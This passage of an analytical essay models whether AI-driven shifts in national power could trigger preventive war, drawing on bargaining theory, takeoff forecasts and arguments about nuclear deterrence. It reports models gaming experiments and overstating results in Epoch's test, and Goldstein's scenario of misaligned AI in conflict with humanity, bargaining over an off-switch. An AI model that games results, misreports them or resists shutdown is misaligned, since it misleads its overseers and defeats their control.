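With a rise of four points, war today is worth 10 to the declining state, and war next year has a present value of 8.83. The rising state would have to give the declining state 1.17 to make up the difference, but it can give only this year's benefits, which are worth 1. With a rise of three points, it would have to give only 0.98, so the states stay at peace.

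Whether the steady ten-year rise from 0.5 to 0.9 leads to war depends on the protocol. At four points a year, the shift is well below the threshold if the declining state makes the offers, so there is no war, but if the rising state makes them, the declining state attacks immediately. Under that protocol, the result also reverses for the government that recognised the surge too late. Accepting decline in year 5 is worth only 1.96 to it, so it attacks.

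Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* analyses a similar bargaining arrangement in which the available benefits vary randomly from round to round. The rising player makes all the offers, and it always prefers conceding benefits to its rival over fighting, because it keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Fighting starts only when the concession needed to prevent it is larger than the benefits available in that round. Rounds with small benefits are therefore the most dangerous. Anything that lets the rising player concede more at once, such as access to credit or help from a third party, makes peace easier to keep.

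### What happens to the one-third ceiling

The one-step test implied that, if the two sides start out equal, no shift could justify a war that would destroy a third or more of all benefits. That limit disappears when the rising state makes the demands. The table shows how large a rise within one year must be to guarantee war under each protocol, for *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.96.

| Cost of war (*d*) | Declining state makes the offers | Rising state makes the offers |
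|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.2 | 28 points | 3.1 points |
| 0.3 | 47 points | 3.9 points |
| 0.5 | No rise is enough | 6.3 points |
| 0.8 | No rise is enough | 19 points |
| 0.9 | No rise is enough | 40 points |

The ceiling assumed that a helpless state would keep whatever is saved by avoiding war. If the rising state makes the demands, the helpless state gets nothing, so war today is rational if it is worth more than a single year of benefits. At δ = 0.96, this is true for any *d* below 0.92, and that limit approaches 1 as δ does.

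So the destructiveness of a war between nuclear powers is a weaker safeguard against preventive war than the one-step test suggests. It still offers some protection, since a war that destroyed 90% of everything would be rational only with a rise of 40 points in one year. But a government that expected its rival to dictate terms could rationally start a war that would ruin both countries.

Real negotiations probably fall between these extremes. If the two states will split the savings from peace equally once the shift is over, a one-year jump from 0.5 has to be about 16 points to cause war, roughly halfway between 3 and 28. None of these models explains what decides the split. A state that had lost most of its chance of winning might keep some leverage if it could still do its rival serious damage. A decisive strategic advantage in AI would presumably take away that leverage, so a government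 that fears that its rival will gain one should give more weight to the lower thresholds.

### Whether ordinary growth is fast enough

Krainin presents the result as a link between the bargaining models and Power Transition Theory, a school of thought that emphasises long-term shifts in national power. Powell had been sceptical of such a link. The model in Powell's 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power* also let the rival grow stronger over many periods, but its condition for war compared the shift in a single period with the costs of fighting. Powell suggested that differences in economic growth move military power too slowly to cause war this way, but cautioned that plausible values for the parameters of such a simple model are extremely hard to find.

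The same doubt appears in later work. Powell returned to the problem in work on random benefits and noted that the models are too general to calibrate seriously and that the shift they require seems suspiciously large. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare.

Part of the disagreement is about logic, and Krainin has the stronger argument on that part. As the two-year example shows, small yearly shifts add up when both sides can see where they lead.

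Krainin's condition doesn't settle the other part, which is whether economic growth is fast enough in practice. Suppose two economies are equal in size, one grows about 4% a year faster than the other, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. These assumptions are generous for a large economy, yet *p* rises by only about one percentage point in the first year.

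At δ = 0.96, that pace is too slow for the discounted war value to grow, so Krainin's condition fails however little war would destroy. At δ = 0.99, the value peaks after about 27 years, but the condition holds only if war would destroy less than about 6% of all benefits. Powell's doubt about growth therefore still applies in a many-year model if the declining state makes the offers.

It holds up less well if the rising state makes the demands. With *d* = 0.2, the yearly threshold is about 3.1 points at δ = 0.96 but only about 0.8 points at δ = 0.99, so a one-point rise exceeds it only in the second case. Whether ordinary growth can cause a preventive war therefore depends on how patient the declining state is and who will dictate terms later, both of which are very hard to observe.

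Both authors' models also assume that the shift happens on a known schedule, whatever the states do. Powell gives this assumption as one reason to be suspicious of very large shifts, since a declining state can usually offset part of its decline by moving spending from consumption to arms.

The rising state might also be able to control the pace of the shift. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength, so each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. The two never fight as long as small gains in territory bring only small gains in strength, because the state making the demands keeps each one just small enough for its rival to accept.

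A gain that cannot be divided, such as a mountain pass that gives its owner a sudden military advantage, can break this pattern. Powell finds that if war destroys a share *d* of the benefits, such a gain must raise its owner's chance of winning by at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to guarantee fighting. At *d* = 0.2, that is 25 percentage points.

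## Estimating how fast AI would shift power

Krainin's condition takes the future path of *p* as known. A government worried about AI would have to build that path from three estimates: how fast AI capability will grow, how long the leading country will stay ahead, and how long new capability will take to become usable military or economic power. Forecasters have put most of their effort into capability growth, so the other two estimates are much rougher.

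### Turning a takeoff forecast into *T*

*T* runs from the time when *p* starts to climb to the time when the rival's discounted war value peaks. If the rival keeps its lead throughout, and a delay is the time a new capability takes to reach armed forces or factories, then roughly:

***T* = length of capability growth + delay for the last gains − delay for the first gains**

Suppose AI goes from human level to superintelligence in one year. The rival can use its first new capabilities, perhaps in cyber operations, six months after developing them, but the last ones need new weapons that take five years to build. *T* is then 1 + 5 − 0.5 = 5.5 years.

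If every gain took exactly five years to reach the field, the shift would start five years later, giving the declining state more warning, but *T* would still be only one year. Slow procurement therefore stretches the shift only when some gains arrive well before others.

The date when AGI arrives doesn't determine *T* either. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and a six-month takeoff may be predicting a faster shift in power than someone who expects AGI in 2027 and a ten-year takeoff.

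### How fast capability is growing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives people and AI models the same tasks to estimate each model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year.

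METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

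A bigger problem is that AI does best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

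Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Even a correct horizon would be hard to turn into a forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that it's unclear what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

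The length of a takeoff depends more directly on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR had unusual access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

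A small experiment points the same way. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight with Opus 4.6. This 1.8-fold speed-up compares two AI models on one task, so it doesn't measure how much faster research is with AI than without it.

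The research group Epoch AI found that models were still far from doing all of AI R&D themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave each of two models 3,000 hours of AI chip time and asked it to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

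Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that had probably memorised the human technique did better but still fell short of it. The test covered a single invention, and Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement. Still, the result shows why a large speed-up in coding doesn't necessarily mean AI can run a research programme.

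### How forecasters arrive at a takeoff length

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematics behind many of these forecasts. Let *A* be the level of AI capability, and let *f*(*A*) be how fast capability grows at that level. The time needed to climb from *A*₀ to *A*₁ is:

*t* = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to *A*₁

Modellers often assume that *f*(*A*) = *kA*ʳ, where *r* measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. At *r* = 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and below 1 it keeps falling. The illustrative table shows how long a thousandfold gain would take if capability initially doubled every year.

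| Strength of feedback (*r*) | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21.5 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.2 | 5.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 |

Doubling the initial pace would halve every figure. A modest difference in the estimate of *r* is therefore enough to change the predicted length of a takeoff from two decades to five years.

Ord objects that equations of this kind treat the feedback as instantaneous. In practice, developers have to build each generation of AI before it can help with the next, which takes what Ord calls the generation time. He shows that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. If superintelligence were six generations away and each took at least two months, the takeoff would last at least a year, however much each generation improved on the last.

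*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) examines whether AI's contribution to AI research is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By its rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived.

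That would put *r* below 1 for now. But Cunningham and colleagues also found that the figure had been rising, and they published in September, before METR's findings on Anthropic.

Computing power could hold the process back even if AI does all the thinking, because experiments require it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well extra research labour can substitute for computing power. In its baseline model, labour substitutes well, so progress could accelerate without more chips. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, extra labour achieves little without more computing power. The available data did not settle which model was right.

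Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, because more AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. Computing power could still become a limit later. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster, even without further acceleration. Ten years of progress at the old rate would then take 3.3 to 5 years.

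The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects something faster. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. It extrapolates several trends, including AI's skill at choosing experiments, engineers' reports of their own productivity, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated. The extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

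The forecasters also ran their own simulation of AI progress and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up. The median date in those runs was February 2027, but it was later when they also required the runs to match the slower pace in May 2026. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Since they expect the automated researcher during 2027, they evidently think getting from there to AI better than top experts could take less than a year. They also cite a simple model by Davidson, in which superintelligence takes about a year if software improvements alone can keep accelerating progress.

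Several of these methods depend on data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasts have also changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's simulation gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower path. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of a software-only feedback loop within three years at about 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks one is more likely than not in that time. Such a loop might compress ten years of progress into six months, but Erdil sees too little evidence that better AI could keep extracting large gains from a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

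Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about whether rapid feedback will start soon, and much less about how fast progress would be if it did. A government should consider the fast and slow cases separately, because averaging a six-month takeoff with a ten-year one gives a timeline that fits neither case.

### How long a lead lasts

If the declining state is following the same path a few months behind, its own gains will start to offset its rival's. Suppose the leader fields its new capabilities evenly over five years, and the follower does the same starting six months later. The gap in fielded power stops growing after six months, at a tenth of what it would have reached against a country that stood still. If both took one year instead of five, the gap would reach half. In both cases *p* stops rising after six months, so *T* is half a year.

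The gap would eventually close, but in Krainin's model even a temporary lead can cause war, because the rising state could fight or make demands at its peak. It could also use the lead to stop the follower from catching up.

The American lead over China appears small when judged by public models. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, scored the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 in October 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That was two points above GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. But the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, notes that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. Comparing public models could therefore miss much of a lead.

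Europe shows that a country or region can stay fairly close to the leading AI models with very little computing power. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) put European companies 6–12 months behind the leading models, although Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Staying close might be harder once AI does most of the research, because a country's computing power would then determine how many AI systems it could run as researchers.

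Theft could shorten a lead abruptly. If an automated researcher were built soon, Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, warns in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A thief would still need enough chips to run and improve what it stole.

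Faster growth has the opposite effect. Ord points out that AI improving itself would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. At today's doubling time of 3.6 months, a leader six months ahead has a time horizon about 3.2 times its rival's. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the same lead would make it about 10 times its rival's. A lead of a few months may therefore matter far more during a fast takeoff.

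### How long capability takes to become power

Software can spread to existing computers within days, so cyber operations, intelligence analysis and planning would probably change first. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. In that scenario, power would shift with almost no wait for new weapons or factories. Whether software could do so much to a nuclear-armed state concerns the size of the shift rather than its speed.

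Most economic power from AI depends on it doing ordinary work reliably, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to that. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might improve rapidly at AI research but more slowly at the broader skills an economy needs. Political and regulatory limits could slow its use further.

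AI is further behind at physical work. In late 2025, Negele and colleagues found that AI still struggled to operate robots on its own and that impressive demonstrations often relied on a human controlling the robot remotely. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots doing simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Running a shipyard or a missile factory would require much more.

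Past projects give a rough idea of how long hardware takes to develop and build. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. War can shorten these times a great deal. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941, and by 1944 it was producing roughly one aircraft an hour.

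These examples suggest that large factories take about three to five years to build, and that a complex new weapon takes more than ten to develop in peacetime. Superintelligence could shorten both times, probably by speeding up design more than construction or testing. A military could also get some of the gains sooner by putting better software into drones and missiles it already owned. By the formula above, those early gains would lengthen *T* if the later ones still had to wait for new factories.

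### Why a doubling time is not a rate of change in *p*

METR's 3.6-month doubling time is not the speed at which power is shifting, because a win probability cannot exceed 1. A rival with an even chance of winning could double that chance at most once.

The value of *p* also depends on how the two sides compare. If the time horizons of both countries' AI double every 3.6 months and one country stays six months behind, the ratio between them remains about 3.2 for as long as the trend lasts. Any effect of that ratio on *p* also stays constant, even though both time horizons grow tenfold each year.

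There is also no known way to convert a capability ratio into a chance of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of winning equal the ratio raised to some power *k*. A ratio of 3.2 then gives the leader a 76% chance of winning if *k* = 1 but only 53% if *k* = 0.1, and no benchmark provides a value for *k*.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

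### A range for *T*

The evidence supports a range of roughly one to twenty years if the leader stays ahead. The cases in the table are illustrations, and all figures are in years.

| Case | Capability growth | Delay for first gains | Delay for last gains | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, and software alone shifts power | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fast takeoff, followed by wartime-style production | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
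| AI research two to three times faster, with wartime-style production | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| No lasting speed-up, with peacetime procurement | 10 | 1 | 12 | 21 |

A *T* of about a year requires both a fast takeoff and large military effects from equipment that already exists. The forecasts for 2027 support only the fast takeoff. If most of the advantage has to come from equipment made in new factories, the shift takes four or five years even with a one-year takeoff. If a follower stays close behind, *p* could stop rising much sooner and at a lower level.

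Demonstrations that AI alone can disable an opponent's existing forces would shorten the estimate most. Evidence that each point on the Epoch index now makes research at least 15% more productive would also shorten it, as would models passing tests like Epoch's without help. If research slowed whenever computing power stopped growing, capability growth would probably take years. For hardware, the most useful thing to watch is how long AI-run projects take to go from a design to working factories, because we can't tell from past projects how much of that time AI would save.

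## Estimating how much AI would shift power

A country could have far better AI than its rival and still be hardly more likely to win a war. How much its chance of winning, *p*, rises depends on what the AI lets its armed forces do, and above all on whether the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Before estimating the size of the rise, a government has to work out whose chance of winning is growing.

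### Who is rising and who is declining

The country with the best AI is not necessarily the rising state. Suppose that, without AI, China's chance of winning a war against the United States would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 over ten years. If American AI offset that gain, China's chance would stay at 0.5 and neither government would have a motive for preventive war.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a country's power over a rival would depend on the gap in their capabilities, so reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not make it supreme. If China stayed nearly level with the United States, it would probably remain a great power. Russia has much less hope of competing in AI, so the same American progress could make it a declining state even if China's position hardly changed. Each pair of countries therefore needs its own estimate of *p*.

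The rising party might also be AI itself. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining model, with the same *p* and *d*, to a conflict between AI systems and humanity. These systems have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as people. Goldstein expects their power to keep growing because AI improves predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gains abilities suddenly, and may come to improve itself. Humanity is then the declining party and has the usual reason not to trust a bargain.

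Some obvious compromises between people and AI systems would make the problem worse by shifting power further. People would give up a little power by letting AI systems improve themselves a little, and AI systems would give up a little by accepting an off-switch. Goldstein therefore suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities.

Goldstein leaves out AI that is vastly stronger than humanity, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows, and eventually has little reason to bargain. A state that became vastly stronger than its rivals would be in a similar position.

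The two conflicts can overlap. Delaney notes that a misaligned American superintelligence, whose goals its developers had failed to control, could disempower both the United States and China. That would be a disaster for China, but it wouldn't raise America's *p*, because America would lose too. If both governments believed this could happen, each would have its own reason to keep a promise to stop.

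### The case for a very large shift

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Delaney distinguishes this from an "overwhelming" advantage, which would let a state get its way with almost no harm to itself. In the model, a decisive advantage puts *p* close to 1, and an overwhelming one also means that a later war would do the rising state little harm. That prospect can make even a very destructive war today look rational to a rival, as the one-step test showed.

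New weapons are the most familiar route to such a lead. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He imagined hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's forces, swarms of autonomous drones, new weapons of mass destruction and impenetrable missile defences. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares the only country with superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is limited because several of the states now likely to decline could destroy American cities, whereas the Aztecs could not harm Spain. A new weapon would give its owner a decisive advantage over those states only if it removed that threat.

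In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) explains how AI might let one country take away another's secure second strike. A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. To take this away, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos within minutes, before the defender could launch, and then shoot down any missiles launched by those that survived. Pimpale argues that this has always been physically possible but too expensive.

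If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten dollars for every dollar its enemy spends. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would reverse. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford radar satellites that search for submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

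By Pimpale's own cost figures, a tenfold cut looks difficult. At two American rocket companies, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending, and making and launching the product accounts for the other 31–51%. Even if AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, production costs would also have to fall to between a fifth and a third of their present level. Pimpale notes that production includes much office work and that many components are expensive mainly because of design and testing, so this isn't out of the question.

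### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also pull ahead through growth alone. Forethought's argument begins with what happens once AI and robots can do all work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, which would produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. It represents this with the equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the size of an economy at the start, *t* is time, and *k* sets the pace of growth. Since *Y*₀ appears in the denominator, larger economies grow faster. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world has 40%. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the rest of the world has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger bloc produces 86% of world output. Once the larger bloc has grown a hundredfold, it produces 98%.

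The argument works only for a country or bloc that starts with more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it has more than half. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half on its own, and notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American to foreign output grew eightfold, the United States would have a little over 70% of world output.

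Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, and German factories would use them to build the new machines in Germany. To outgrow everyone else, the leader would probably need a large, coordinated effort to stop this. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that copying would become much harder once AI did the research, because there would be no human researchers to leak secrets and no human spy could join the research team.

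A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by seizing resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

Most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much, as Forethought acknowledges. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models what would happen if AGI did everything human workers can do. In this model, wider use of AI provides experience that improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. But the gaps between leader and follower in technology and AI use each tend to close on their own, as technology spreads and the leader's use levels off. If computing hardware is plentiful, the leader can pull away even without an intelligence explosion, provided the product of the two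 feedback effects exceeds the product of the rates at which the two gaps close.

No data exist on the strength of the feedback, so Sytsma lets each effect range from 0 to 1. The closing rates are at most 0.30 and 0.36 a year, so their product is at most 0.108. Two feedback effects drawn at random between 0 and 1 have a product above 0.108 about 65% of the time. The model shows that growth could produce lasting dominance, but how often it does so in simulations is weak evidence of how likely that is.

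Both analyses concern economic size, not war. Forethought explicitly sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, and Sytsma distinguishes having the economic capacity to dominate from intending to dominate.

### Fearon's case that nuclear weapons would still deter

Thirty years after his original model, Fearon argues in a chapter of the collection from Perry World House and RAND that AGI is unlikely to enable any country to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state. To do that, AGI would have to provide either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence.

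A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons all at once, which requires thousands of sensors, missiles and pieces of software to work as intended. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the whole plan would work only 37% of the time. Real plans tolerate some failures, but one surviving submarine could still destroy many cities.

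Nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could give leaders a trustworthy estimate of the odds of success, because it would have no data from comparable events. A simulation might be excellent or badly wrong, and the leaders could not tell which before they attacked.

The defender can also keep making an attack harder by adding decoys, moving its forces at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If the attacker could find submarines anywhere in the ocean, the defender could put its missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal. Hacking might disable the defender's command system for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

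Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can overload the sensors that track them. A threatened country could also get around even a flawless missile shield by sending a bomb by underwater drone or smuggling one into a city in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

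Fearon's one large exception is AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's weapons. He isn't sure what could be done about that, though he considers mind control on that scale fanciful. He also expects AGI to help in wars against countries without nuclear weapons and in fights over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. A country that could disable its enemy's military networks while protecting its own might gain a great deal in such a war, at least for a time.

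Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of warfare. According to Weisiger, AGI might find the best available gamble, but it would still be a gamble, because a competent enemy avoids being predictable. Germany, for example, defeated France in 1940 with a plan that could have left its own army encircled. Even a state that won might not get what it wanted. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it preferred.

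### Replies to Fearon

The best reply, from *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, is that nuclear states have managed to respond to new threats so far because the threats arrived slowly. If the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could diversify its nuclear forces. The essay concludes that a state without comparable AI would eventually fall too far behind to keep its deterrent.

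Pimpale's cost argument supports this reply. A lagging country can build more silos and submarines, but if each one costs more than the weapons that defeat it, the country will lose the arms race. Fearon himself says that how quickly and how well a country responded would depend on its politics and organisations. He gives good reasons to think countermeasures exist, but much less evidence that a government would adopt them in time.

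The reply depends on the follower's costs staying high. If the follower is only months behind in AI, its submarines and decoys should become cheaper too. Pimpale also doesn't discuss smuggled bombs, which don't require the follower to compete with the leader in industrial production. The threat to a second strike is therefore greatest for a country that is far behind, has few weapons and notices the danger late.

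In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that how much is at stake in the AI race depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, states will still face significant limits on what they can impose on nuclear-armed adversaries. If it doesn't, AI could give one state an unrivalled ability to coerce the others.

### How AGI would turn into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. The country that built it would have to apply it to particular tasks that were worth doing, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. In some cases, turning AGI into power could prove unworkable.

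Stokes names five mechanisms through which AGI could affect the balance between the two countries. They have very different effects in the bargaining model.

| Stokes's mechanism | Likely effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity | Makes the total larger, and raises *p* if the extra output goes into effective weapons |
| Greater influence over the world's information | May win allies and concessions without changing *p* |
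| New military capabilities | Raises *p* directly, by an amount that depends on the rival's nuclear forces |
| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | Harms both sides and may lower *p* |
| Political effects that follow from AGI | Could raise or lower *p*, for example by strengthening or dividing a society |

Two of the five could weaken the country that builds AGI first. A government that assumes every advance in its rival's AI raises *p* will therefore overestimate the shift.

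### What nuclear deterrence changes in the model

Nuclear weapons can limit the rise in *p* itself. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Better AI doesn't make a government care more about what it is fighting for, and a government fighting for its survival will accept a very high risk of escalation.

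They also raise *d*, but the effect on the declining state's decision depends on whether they raise it for both a war today and a later one. Suppose *p* is 0.5 today, δ is 0.96 and the declining state makes the offers. A war today would destroy half of all benefits, so fighting now is worth the equivalent of 0.25 a year to the declining state. If *p* jumps to 0.95 next year and a war then would be equally destructive, waiting could be worth up to 0.54 a year, so the declining state has no reason to attack. If the rising state will also be able to disarm its rival, a later war might destroy only 5% of benefits. Waiting is then worth at most 0.13 a year, so the declining state attacks.

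Losing a second-strike capability therefore raises the rival's chance of winning a later war and removes much of what would have made the rival hesitate to start one, but it does not make a war today less destructive.

Finally, nuclear weapons can break the assumption that the winner takes everything. Two nuclear powers might fight over an island or a sphere of influence while each kept its homeland and government whatever happened. Let *g* be the share of all benefits that a war could actually transfer, and let Δ be the size of the shift, as before. For very patient states, the one-step test becomes:

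***g*Δ > *d*/(1 − *d*)**

If *g* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.2, the shift Δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. But a limited war might destroy much less, and at *d* = 0.02 a shift of about eight percentage points is enough. So a secure second strike can rule out a preventive war for survival and still leave a motive for a limited one, if both sides can keep it limited. With nuclear weapons on both sides, neither government could be sure of that, and *d* should include any risk of escalation.

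### Wealth and influence that don't change who would win

North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Fearon points out that its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion, and that the United States, despite its enormous advantage, has not been able to stop the North Korean weapons programme. A rival made ten times richer by AI might face the same limits against any country with a secure second strike.

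If *p* doesn't change, the shift can never meet the one-step test, however rich the rising state becomes. The declining state may still lose markets, allies and prestige. Once its share falls below what it could get by fighting, it can threaten war and demand more, and the rising state can offer it a better deal. The two states may dispute the terms bitterly, but there is no commitment problem, because the rising state's chance of winning hasn't changed and it will still have reason to keep the deal next year.

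Wealth matters for preventive war when it raises a state's chance of winning. Pimpale's interceptors are one way this could happen. Another is a change in the sources of military strength. *National Power After AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that industrialisation made factories and access to certain resources central to national power. Industrialisation unfolded over decades, and it mattered because of how much it eventually changed. An AI-led boom could have a similarly large effect, but an estimate of *p* should include only the part that would help to win a war.

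### Low, middle and high values for the final *p*

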